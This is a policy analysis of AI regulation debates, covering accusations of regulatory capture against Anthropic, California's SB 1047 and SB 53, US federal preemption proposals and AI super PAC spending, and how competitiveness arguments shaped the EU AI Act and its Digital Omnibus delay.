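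On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025). He also said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. He repeated the charge in August 2026, when he said Anthropic wanted "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that license drivers and vehicles.

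### When compliance costs protect large companies

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of capture in 1971. A rule that keeps out competitors can be very valuable to a few established companies, while each of their millions of customers loses too little to fight it. The companies therefore lobby harder, and regulation comes to serve them. Andreessen's term "bootleggers" comes from another economist, Bruce Yandle, who observed that such companies do best when sincere campaigners make the public case for the rule.

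If a law costs every company $2 million a year, it takes 20% of revenue from a start-up with $10 million in revenue, but only 0.02% from a company with $10 billion. The large company still loses $2 million, so it gains overall only if the law removes competitors that would have cost it more than that. For this to happen, the law must cover those competitors and add noticeably to what they would have to spend anyway.

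Frontier AI laws mostly don't meet either condition. At the prices used earlier for SB 1047, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, so another $2 million would add less than 1.5%. A new company is far more likely to fail because it can't afford the computers than because of that extra $2 million. Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a similar argument in August 2026 in reply to criticism from the investor Gavin Baker. He said AI tends to concentrate economic power because powerful models need so much computing.

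First-year compliance with the AI Act's high-risk rules can cost more than twice as much as developing the product. The companies that stand to gain from this are mostly established makers of products like medical devices and recruitment software, while developers of frontier models gain less directly, if at all.

Large companies can have an advantage in compliance without eliminating their competitors. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, points out that restaurant chains can probably follow food safety rules more cheaply than family businesses can, but San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants. He argues that the public is better off with the rules. The restaurants are a counterexample to the claim that any regulation leads to monopoly, but they don't show how many small AI companies a particular law would discourage.

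### What the companies lobbied for

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which suggests they didn't see it as a way to keep out small developers. OpenAI also used the argument that regulation hurts small companies to resist rules aimed at large companies like itself. According to AI News, it wrote to Governor Newsom in August 2025, while the legislature was considering SB 53, to warn him against rules that might push start-ups out of California. The letter didn't mention SB 53, which applied its full duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

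Even if all this is true, Sacks could still be right about Anthropic, whose position has changed considerably. In 2024 it persuaded California's legislators to limit the attorney general's power under SB 1047 to sue before any harm had occurred. On 21 August it told Newsom that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that it wasn't certain (Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) quotes the letter). Amodei later told KQED that the company had "mixed feelings" because the bill's precise tests might soon have become outdated.

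In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53 without such reservations. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), published in June 2026, went much further. It proposed requiring large developers to test their models for catastrophic risks, hire an independent evaluator, and publish a risk report every six months. It also said governments should have some way to "block or deter" the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. The framework thus proposed enforcement before harm occurs, which Anthropic had opposed two years earlier.

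Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 has a plausible commercial explanation. Anthropic said the bill would formalise practices the company already followed, so complying would cost it little and might cost its competitors more. But by Anthropic's account, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar practices, so the advantage would be small. It would also come at the expense of other very large companies, which is not what Sacks alleged.

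Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, answered Sacks a week after the first accusation. He said Anthropic had supported SB 53's exemption for companies below $500 million in revenue and had proposed an early version of it. This is the best evidence against the charge, because a company trying to burden start-ups would have little reason to exempt them. He also said that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. That argument is weaker, because some start-ups train their own models and compete with Anthropic.

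The timing of Anthropic's change fits both self-interest and sincere concern. Its annual revenue, projected from recent sales, rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $65 billion in August 2026, so it had far more to protect when it called for stricter rules. Over the same period, its models became much better at finding and exploiting software flaws, which would also alarm a company that sincerely feared its own technology.

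Albergotti (2025) thinks Anthropic's leaders mean what they say (*White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). He also quotes Liron Shapira, an AI safety commentator, who agrees that the staff are sincere but thinks the company benefits from presenting safety as a problem it can solve. A sincere company can support a rule that happens to shield it, so it is better to judge the rule by its likely effects.

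### Who would Anthropic's proposal cover?

The duties in Anthropic's framework apply only to a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 operations and also either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. An ordinary start-up would be exempt even if it crossed the compute threshold. The spending test could apply to a new competitor before it had much revenue, but a company that spends $1 billion a year on research can afford a compliance team.

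Sacks's complaint about a "DMV" was partly about delay, with "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval". Anthropic's framework doesn't require approval for each release. The evaluator would review a company's models regularly, and the government could act if the company skipped the evaluation or released a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. Possible penalties include a ban on releasing further models until the company fixes the problem. Anthropic also suggests requiring officials to seek these penalties in court and barring them from acting on their own assessment of risk. However, the framework gives legislators several options, so a law based on it could be stricter.

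A law could require testing before release without creating an endless queue. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a proposal that would let developers release a model if government evaluators missed a deadline. The paper also counts only about five frontier laboratories, which makes a long queue unlikely, although each laboratory may release several models a year.

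Size exemptions are the best answer to the capture argument, but they also make the law less safe because they can miss a small company with a very efficient method. Legislators could also lower the limits later. Andreessen predicted that this would happen with a proposed tax on fortunes above $100 million, and Anthropic itself wants an agency to review the coverage criteria every year. Critics are right to watch those reviews, but a possible future amendment doesn't cost start-ups anything today.

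Exempt companies might still pay for compliance indirectly, through higher prices for the models they use. But if a developer the size of Anthropic spent $100 million a year on compliance and passed all of it on to customers, its prices would rise by only about 0.15%.

Perault's point about start-ups without lawyers also applies more to some laws than to others. A founder can easily tell whether the company earns $500 million, but may need a lawyer to work out whether a recruitment tool is high-risk under the AI Act, even if it isn't. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*, a16z's principle is to regulate harmful uses of AI and leave research and development alone. But rules that impose duties on particular uses tend to reach many small companies, while rules on frontier models reach a few very large ones. a16z could avoid this problem by supporting penalties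 for harmful uses afterwards instead of paperwork in advance, but that would give up the chance to prevent the worst harms.

### Developers of open-weight models

Developers who publish their models' weights can't monitor other people's copies, add safeguards to them or switch them off, and size exemptions don't solve this problem. A duty to test a model before release costs open-weight and closed developers about the same, but an open-weight developer can't obey a duty to control later copies, however much it spends.

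SB 1047's final text avoided this by limiting the shutdown requirement to copies under the developer's control. Anthropic's framework is less clear, because its section on developers' duties doesn't mention open-weight models. Under the framework, officials could in extreme cases require a company to restrict access to a model it had already released, which an open-weight developer could not do. They would also judge a model's danger after taking its safeguards into account. An open-weight model could therefore fail where an equally capable hosted model would pass, because users can cheaply strip its safeguards.

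A rule of this kind would favour companies that keep their models closed, including Anthropic. It would not necessarily favour large companies over small ones, because Meta and Amazon have both published model weights and small developers would be exempt. But if large companies stopped publishing weights, start-ups that build on free models might have to pay a closed developer instead. This is the most plausible way for a frontier law to hurt small companies that it doesn't cover.

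Developers of closed models can have commercial reasons to be cautious about openness. When OpenAI kept the details of GPT-4 secret in 2023, its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, said that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". Still, a heavier burden on open-weight models doesn't prove regulatory capture, because the same ability is more dangerous in a model that nobody can recall after its release.

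According to Kahn, Amodei wants rules that allow for open-weight models but also deal with their particular dangers. A law could do this by requiring developers to test a model with its safeguards removed before they publish it, while giving them no duties afterwards over copies they don't control. A developer whose model passed could then publish it on the same terms as before. One whose model failed would have to keep it closed, and would reasonably complain that a competitor could still sell access to an equally capable model.

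## How did the case against state AI laws spread across the United States?

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, but his stated reasons differed from its opponents' main arguments. In his veto message he wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could create a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill took no account of how a model was used. OpenAI had wanted California to leave the subject to the federal government, but Newsom thought a California-only approach might well be justified while Congress failed to act, as long as it was based on evidence.

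Newsom's first reason can't fully explain the veto, because a year later he signed SB 53, which kept the same compute threshold. The bills differed mainly in what they required. SB 53 omits the vetoed bill's duty of reasonable care, shutdown requirement and compulsory outside audit. After the veto, a working group convened by Newsom published a report on frontier models, and Senator Scott Wiener built SB 53 around its recommendations.

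Legislators weakened SB 53 further as it advanced. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing that September, lists the changes they made "to address opposition concerns". They dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for the full duties from $100 million to $500 million. They also barred California's cities and counties from making their own frontier AI rules, so they evidently accepted the argument against a patchwork of laws when it applied to local governments.

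### From the moratorium to an executive order

Before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, opponents were already using it to argue for a national rule. An article in The Washington Times (2024) on 21 September warned of an "inefficient patchwork of state laws" and recommended that Congress override them. The following May, the House passed its ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, with no federal rules to replace state laws. Alliance for the Future (2025), an advocacy group, urged the Senate to keep the moratorium and avoid "a fragmented regulatory landscape".

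The moratorium was part of a budget bill, and Senate rules require everything in such a bill to concern money. Senator Ted Cruz therefore tied it to a $42.5 billion programme for extending broadband. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, argued that his revised text still banned state AI rules outright, and that it probably put the whole programme's money at risk, not just the $500 million the bill added. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The moratorium's supporters didn't have the votes to keep it, but the tally exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted for removal after a compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn collapsed.

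President Trump took up the argument in November, demanding one federal standard "instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes", as Jung (2026) recounts in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*. On 11 December he signed Executive Order 14365. The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and denied some broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

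An executive order can't repeal a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC, a privacy group, has contested each federal attempt since then to override state AI laws, arguing that no president or agency has that power. The order can still make legislators worry about a lawsuit or a lost grant. Shipan and Volden found this kind of pressure from a higher level of government with smoking bans.

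The White House also intervened directly in Utah, where Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, had proposed a frontier AI bill. It sent a letter calling the bill "unfixable", and the bill died in the state Senate. Defying the White House on AI doesn't seem to have hurt Fiefia much, since he then unseated a sitting state senator, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

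### From a federal ceiling to a federal floor

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Unlike the moratorium, it would have imposed federal duties on frontier developers. In return, it would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

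Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn a floor into "a federal ceiling". Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project used almost the same words in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, so supporters of regulation share phrases too. Carson's group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan not to ban state AI laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet for frontier safety but considered it "net-negative" because of its preemption.

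The sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) describes three tiers of duties. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a transparency report and report serious incidents. Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. The largest developers would have to hire a federally licensed evaluator. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

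States could not have added duties on transparency, audits or incident reporting for catastrophic risk, but they could still have regulated how people use AI. This change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the June draft. Then on 19 November Trahan published a revised summary with floor preemption, which would let stricter state laws stand. The full text had not appeared by the end of the month.

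| Proposal | Effect on state laws | Federal duties on developers |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Ten-year ban on regulating AI | None |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Lawsuits, and loss of some broadband money | None directly |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Three-year ban on rules for developing models | Safety frameworks, incident reports, outside verification |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | No new state duties on the subjects it covers | The same subjects, with yearly audits and emergency orders |
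| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Stricter state laws survive | Full text not yet published |

The compute threshold makes the choice between a ceiling and a floor matter in practice. The July bill would let officials raise the threshold but not lower it, and capable models can fall below it. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that most of the year's Claude models did. Under a ceiling, a state that tried to cover such models could have faced the objection that federal law had already settled the matter, whereas a floor would let it go ahead.

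No AI bill had reached the House floor by mid-September, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Any still pending will expire when the new Congress convenes in January.

### How many state laws bind AI developers?

The usual evidence for the patchwork is a count of bills. In *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) counted 1,134 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2025 and 131 that became law. CCIA is a trade group that lobbies for Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive. Its figures come from data that the National Conference of State Legislatures updated on 10 July, when some legislatures, including California's, were still in session.

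Nearly nine in ten of the bills had therefore not become law at the time of the count. CCIA calls the other 131 "AI regulatory" laws, but it doesn't say how many bind AI developers. Its state totals suggest the number is a poor measure of burden. Texas, North Dakota, Utah and Montana together enacted 41 of the laws, while California, New York and Illinois together enacted nine. One of North Dakota's laws forbids stalking or harassing anyone with an AI-powered robot. Montana's include a "right to compute" act, which mainly limits what the government may restrict.

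The document that Trahan's office released with the June draft is a better guide. According to Roll Call, it named five state laws that the draft would displace in whole or in part: California's rules on training-data summaries and on watermarks, and the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. None of the five is among the 131. California passed the first two in 2024, and all three frontier laws took effect or won final approval after the July count. Five is far fewer than 1,134, though the list isn't complete, because Colorado's law also covers some developers.

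### Do the state laws conflict?

Two different laws conflict if obeying one means breaking the other, but not if a company can satisfy both by meeting the stricter one. California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if a life is in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours. A developer that reports every incident to both states within 24 hours meets all three deadlines, though its lawyers still have to check what each state counts as an incident.

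CCIA warns that contradictory laws could force developers to "pick a state whose rules to follow", but its examples are hypothetical and it names no two laws that contradict each other. The frontier laws have been growing more alike, even as opponents took their arguments from Sacramento to Washington. New York reworked the RAISE Act to follow SB 53 closely, and the FRONTIER Act uses California's compute threshold and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage).

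Differences still cost money. Suppose a developer spends $2 million on complying with the strictest state and another $100,000 on adapting its documents for each of the others. Three states would cost $2.2 million, and fifty would cost $6.9 million:

$2 million + 49 × $0.1 million = $6.9 million

These figures are invented, but a company with over $500 million in revenue could pay a bill of that size, while a twenty-person company selling recruitment software in every state could not. The patchwork argument is therefore much stronger against laws on uses of AI, which affect many small businesses, than against frontier laws. The US Chamber of Commerce's Crenshaw writes that 65% of small businesses are concerned about the cost of conflicting state and local AI rules. That survey covers the right companies, but it measures their concern rather than what the rules cost them.

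Some supporters of the FRONTIER Act say they want to end the patchwork of state laws, but the July version would have replaced three similar laws that apply to a handful of large developers. States would still have been free to pass fifty different laws on hiring, lending and other uses.

### The case for one national rule

The best case for a national rule would hold even if states had introduced few AI bills. An AI-assisted attack on the power grid would hurt people in Ohio as much as people in California, but Ohioans can't vote for California's lawmakers. Federal officials can test models against classified intelligence about weapons and foreign hackers, and they could order a company to suspend a model everywhere at once. A state emergency office that receives an incident report can do neither. The constitutional version of the argument is that a state shouldn't govern business beyond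 its borders. In testimony to the House, the policy analyst Adam Thierer cited papers on that theme by a16z and by the law professor Kevin Frazier.

All of this supports replacing state rules with federal ones, but it gives little support to the moratorium, which would have replaced state rules with nothing. In January 2026 the *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026), from a coalition led by Americans for Prosperity, proposed a compromise in which Congress would override state laws temporarily while it worked on a lasting national approach. But Congress has been debating AI since 2023 and has yet to pass a frontier safety law. Keeping state laws until a federal one takes effect would bring the benefits of a national rule without a gap in regulation, though it would mean some duplicated paperwork in the meantime.

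### CCIA's $600 billion

CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preemption would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035. He attributed $561 billion of this to extra tax revenue from faster economic growth and $39 billion to cheaper contracts.

The tax figure starts with a forecast by Penn Wharton, a budget research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035. Wagener applied this to projected GDP and took the government's usual 17.3% share:

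1.5% × $43.9 trillion ≈ $659 billion in extra GDP in 2035

17.3% × $659 billion ≈ $114 billion in extra tax that year

Smaller gains in the earlier years bring the total to $561 billion. Penn Wharton was forecasting the effect of AI, but Wagener credits the whole gain to preemption. This in effect assumes that without preemption, AI would add nothing to the economy for ten years. Penn Wharton still expected growth when it published its forecast in September 2025, after the states had enacted the 131 laws.

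The real figure depends on how much of the gain state laws would prevent. Preemption would raise $56 billion over the decade if those laws prevented a tenth of the gain, and less than $6 billion if they prevented a hundredth. Wagener gives no evidence for any particular share, and he doesn't subtract the value of any harm the laws might prevent.

The $39 billion estimate has a similar weakness. Wagener started with $1.3 trillion in federal spending on consultants, accountants and other professionals over ten years. He assumed that AI makes its users 15% more productive and that uniform rules would increase AI use by 20%, and multiplied the two to get a 3% saving. The 20% is a guess, and the multiplication works only if it means that 20 more workers in every hundred would use AI. If half the workers already use AI, a 20% increase adds ten in every hundred, and the saving falls to $19.5 billion.

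Six months earlier, Wagener had put the total at up to $269 billion in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025). The tax portion then rose from $204 billion to $561 billion because he switched to a different forecast of AI's effect on growth. Neither version measures the effects of state laws, so the estimate would have changed just as much if the states had passed none.

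### Who carried the arguments

CCIA also made the same case in several places. It opposed SB 53 in California unless legislators amended it. In March 2026 it opposed SB 5, a broad AI bill in Connecticut. In May it asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto the bill, warning of "a fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it.

Think tanks spread the arguments to states that had no such bill. The Texas Public Policy Foundation warned that rules in the style of SB 1047 threatened American "hegemony in the AI race". It also objected that developers would have to show "zero possibility" of hazardous capabilities, which the bill expressly did not require. It called driving companies out of California "a feature, not a bug", because Texas would welcome them. It is reasonable for Texas to want those companies, but that doesn't support the warning about American hegemony.

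The largest sums went into elections. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited money as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs launched in August 2025 with about $100 million, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who had fought SB 1047, gave it $25 million each. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife were also among its biggest donors. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections.

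### What the super PACs got for their money

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not get an opponent of state AI laws in his place. His defeat may still have frightened other legislators, though that would be hard to observe.

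The most the industry spent on a competitive race in the general election was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Most Republicans whom either network backed in close races also lost.

Leading the Future put most of its general-election money into safe seats. In late October, The Intercept calculated that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races (Bot Mutiny, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026). Spending on safe seats can earn a winner's gratitude, but it makes a group's win rate almost meaningless. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this with the cryptocurrency network Fairshake, which won all 74 races where its candidate was already the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

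These results are weak evidence of what voters think of preemption. Democrats won control of Congress that night, so Republicans were losing close races for many reasons. Voters who were angry about AI were often angry about data centres, as Chow (2026) describes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, and voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Somebody can oppose a nearby data centre and have no opinion about whether California or the federal government should regulate frontier models.

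### Did the arguments change any votes?

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looked for signs of influence in six hearings on AI that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach sorted the witnesses by affiliation and grouped passages from 15 hours of testimony by theme. Industry witnesses and senators both repeatedly said that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies must build it because the alternative is AI with Chinese values. Leach concludes that the industry supplied these ideas and senators adopted them, often without the industry's qualifications.

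The study is good evidence that senators and companies talked about AI in similar ways, but weaker evidence about who influenced whom. Leach quotes Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, saying that the AI genie "is already out of the bottle", and then Senator Cory Booker using the same metaphor. But Booker spoke at the first hearing, in May 2023, and Dally at the third, four months later. Likewise, Senator Chris Coons raised the threat of Chinese values at the first hearing, while the executive Leach quotes on the "Chinese model" didn't testify until the fifth. The senators could have got both ideas from lobbyists or newspapers, or thought of them on their own.

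One person did all the coding, so we can't tell whether another reader would have found the same themes. In the study's main text, ten of sixteen witnesses are from industry, but the appendix lists 21 witnesses, eleven of them at least partly from industry. One of the eleven is Yoshua Bengio, an academic who had called for a pause in AI development. The senators weren't voting on anything, so the study can't link their statements to their actions.

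Votes and signatures are a better test, and by that test the patchwork argument has a poor record. California's legislature passed SB 1047 despite the argument, and Newsom rejected it even though he vetoed the bill. The Senate voted down the moratorium, and Lamont signed Connecticut's law. Utah's bill died after the White House sent a letter, but a Republican legislature might have deferred to a Republican president regardless of the arguments in the letter.

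The strongest evidence of influence is in changes to the wording of bills. Opponents of SB 53 didn't stop it, but they got its audits removed and its maximum penalty cut by 90%. In Congress, pressure worked in the other direction. Obernolte and Trahan narrowed their proposed preemption of state laws after consumer and safety groups objected, and Trahan switched to a federal floor, which states could exceed, sixteen days after an election that gave Democrats the House. The objections may have persuaded her, or she may have realised that her party no longer needed to concede as much. The motives of California's legislators are also unclear, because the committee's analysis lists what they gave up but doesn't show whether they found the objections convincing or only wanted fewer opponents.

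## How did the arguments reach the European Union and its AI Act?

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add duties for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. By the end of the month, European executives had published an open letter against the change, warning that the law would drive companies abroad. Andreessen Horowitz made the same argument about SB 1047 more than a year later.

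Lawmakers in Brussels had already heard similar warnings about the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, two laws on online platforms from 2022. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch group that campaigns on corporate power, traces those warnings. Before the Commission published either proposal, a think tank report funded by Google predicted that the new rules would cost Europe 2 million jobs and €85 billion in GDP. CCIA, an American trade group, warned of consequences for "Europe's wider digital economy", and later made a similar argument against state AI laws in California and Connecticut.

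### The executives' letter

Fortune (2023) reported that more than 150 executives signed the letter, including the heads of Renault and Siemens. In the letter, titled *Artificial Intelligence*, they complained that the Act would burden foundation models regardless of how they were used. They warned, without giving figures, that this "could lead to highly innovative companies moving their activities abroad" and to investors withdrawing their money.

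The executives accepted much regulation. They listed a duty of care in developing models, labels on AI-generated content and safety tests before release as "requirements that must be enforced". A duty of care and safety testing were also central to SB 1047. But they disliked having a detailed statute written while so little was known about the risks. They wanted broad principles applied by an expert EU body, and a legally binding framework with the United States, which would have made it harder for companies to avoid the rules by moving from one side of the Atlantic to the other.

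Nearly all the signatories came from European businesses, ranging from carmakers and supermarkets to start-ups. They included Cédric O, a former French digital minister, and the three founders of the French AI company Mistral. The only one from a large American technology company was Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. His signature directly links the letter to a company that also opposed SB 1047, and the letter's warning resembles that of Sam Altman, who had talked about leaving the EU five weeks earlier. But these links don't show that the whole letter drew on American arguments, since the executives who signed it had their own reasons to worry.

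They also feared losing to the United States, whereas the rival in Washington's argument is China. In the letter, they predicted a productivity gap "between the two sides of the Atlantic". The American argument is about protecting a lead and the European one is about catching up, so evidence for one may not support the other. The Act covers American companies that sell in Europe, so it doesn't favour them there. But an American developer can earn money at home under lighter rules, whereas a European start-up usually begins with European customers.

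### France, Germany and Italy object

In November 2023, as negotiators tried to finish the Act, Italy, France and Germany circulated a joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*. They argued that the risks lay in how people apply AI, "rather than in the technology itself", so developers of foundation models should follow codes of conduct and publish model cards describing each model's abilities, limits and test results. The cards would be compulsory, but there would be no penalties at first. They also opposed a two-tier system with extra duties for some foundation models. Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, called their position a U-turn.

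Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, said Europe had to "regulate the applications and not the technology" to compete at the top level, according to Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Andreessen and Horowitz say they gave the Biden White House much the same advice, but this is only a similarity in wording. A more obvious source for the idea was the Commission's 2021 proposal, which already sorted AI by its uses. The rules for foundation models were added later, so Germany, France and Italy were defending the original design.

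They were also defending companies that were building foundation models, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. By then Cédric O was in charge of Mistral's relations with the EU, and President Macron was known to listen to him, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023). Cédric O had also signed the June letter, which is good evidence that the argument moved from European business to a European government, though it doesn't show what Macron would have thought without him.

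If the law regulates only uses of AI, a small company that builds a recruitment tool on somebody else's model is responsible for the tool but can't see how the developer trained the model. A model card would help, but without penalties the developer would have little to lose by leaving out anything unflattering.

I think the governments' self-regulation approach mostly did not prevail, although SOMO writes that it did. The final Act puts binding duties on all developers of general-purpose models and adds more for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, which is the two-tier system the governments opposed. They did get a code of practice, but as a way to comply with the binding rules rather than a replacement for them.

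### Draghi's report

In September 2024, a month after the Act entered into force, the competitiveness argument gained a much more authoritative advocate in Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank. He had written a report on Europe's economic future at the Commission's request. Much of the report is unrelated to deregulation, and it also recommends better computing infrastructure and connectivity (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2025).

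Collison's *Draghi on Europe* reproduces Draghi's main passages on technology. Draghi counted around 100 technology laws and more than 270 regulators "active in digital networks". That is about ten regulators for each member state, and the count isn't limited to AI. He gave the AI Act's compute threshold, which some of the best models had already passed, as an example of an overcautious law. But the threshold exists to catch the most capable models, so passing it is a problem only if the extra duties are unreasonable, and he doesn't show in this passage that they are. His complaint that the Act overlaps with the GDPR is more specific and easier for legislators to act on.

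SOMO points out that Draghi heard from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft while preparing the report, but from only one consumer organisation. The American companies had a chance to influence it. Still, Draghi is European, the European Commission asked him to write the report, and many of its complaints, such as fragmented national rules and weak venture capital, would have been familiar to European founders.

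In September 2025 Draghi went further and called the AI Act "a source of uncertainty" (Kroet and Genovese, 2025). He wanted the EU to pause the next stage, which covers high-risk systems, "until we better understand the drawbacks" (quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons). Officials would learn very little about the drawbacks from a pause alone, because nobody had yet begun to follow the high-risk duties. They would have to use the time for trials or studies.

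### Vance in Paris

Vice President JD Vance's speech to the Paris AI summit in February 2025 is the clearest case of an argument reaching the EU from America. He asked for international regulation that fosters AI "rather than strangles it", according to Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He also said restrictions would unfairly benefit incumbents, and promised a level playing field for "big tech, little tech and all other developers". "Little tech" is Andreessen Horowitz's phrase, and such a distinctive phrase is better evidence of borrowing than a general complaint about red tape, though by 2025 Vance could have picked it up from many people.

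In the speech, Vance invited other countries to copy the American approach "if it makes sense for your nations". He also put pressure on them, saying that some governments were thinking of "tightening the screws" on American technology companies and that "America cannot and will not accept that".

Vance argued against new laws by citing two older European ones, the Digital Services Act, which he accused of policing opinions, and the GDPR, which he said imposed endless legal costs on small firms. The research on venture investment gives some support to his complaint about the GDPR. *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit* (2025), the complete text posted by the GitHub user lmmx, does not mention the AI Act. It also does not contain the phrase "late to the race", which The Regulatory Review attributed to him.

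### What the Digital Omnibus changed

During 2025 business groups asked the EU to "stop the clock" on the Act. Supporters of a delay said companies needed legal certainty, while opponents feared it would turn a technical matter into a political one, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. On 19 November the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the Act. Talks stalled in the spring of 2026, but negotiators reached a deal in May. Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council, which represents the member states, on 29 June, according to the Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch. It took effect on 27 July, six days before many of the high-risk duties were due to begin.

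The dates below come from an analysis by the law firm Cooley.

| Rule | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, education and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Machine-readable labels on content from AI systems already on sale | August 2026 | December 2026 |
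| Disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes, for new systems | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Ban on "nudifier" apps and AI-generated child abuse material | None | December 2026 |

The Omnibus also narrowed the Act. Most of the Act's high-risk rules no longer apply directly to AI in machinery, which now comes under the EU's machinery regulation. Companies no longer have to "ensure" that their staff understand AI; instead, the Commission and member states have to support companies in teaching it. Some medium-sized companies get paperwork relief previously reserved for smaller ones. But the Omnibus expanded the powers of the EU's AI Office, which now has sole power to supervise many systems whose maker also built the underlying model.

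DLA Piper, another law firm, says the result is neither a suspension of the Act nor wholesale deregulation. That is fair, but the delay will have effects after the December 2027 deadline. A system lawfully on sale before the deadline can stay on sale without meeting the new duties until its maker significantly changes its design. A recruitment program launched in 2027 could therefore avoid those duties for years, leaving job applicants without the protection.

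### Why did the EU delay the high-risk rules?

Cooley gives missing technical standards as the main reason. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, for example, but leaves it to standards bodies to work out how a company can demonstrate this. A company that follows an approved standard is presumed to have obeyed the law. Companies can comply without one, but they have to guess what a regulator will accept, which is hardest for those without lawyers.

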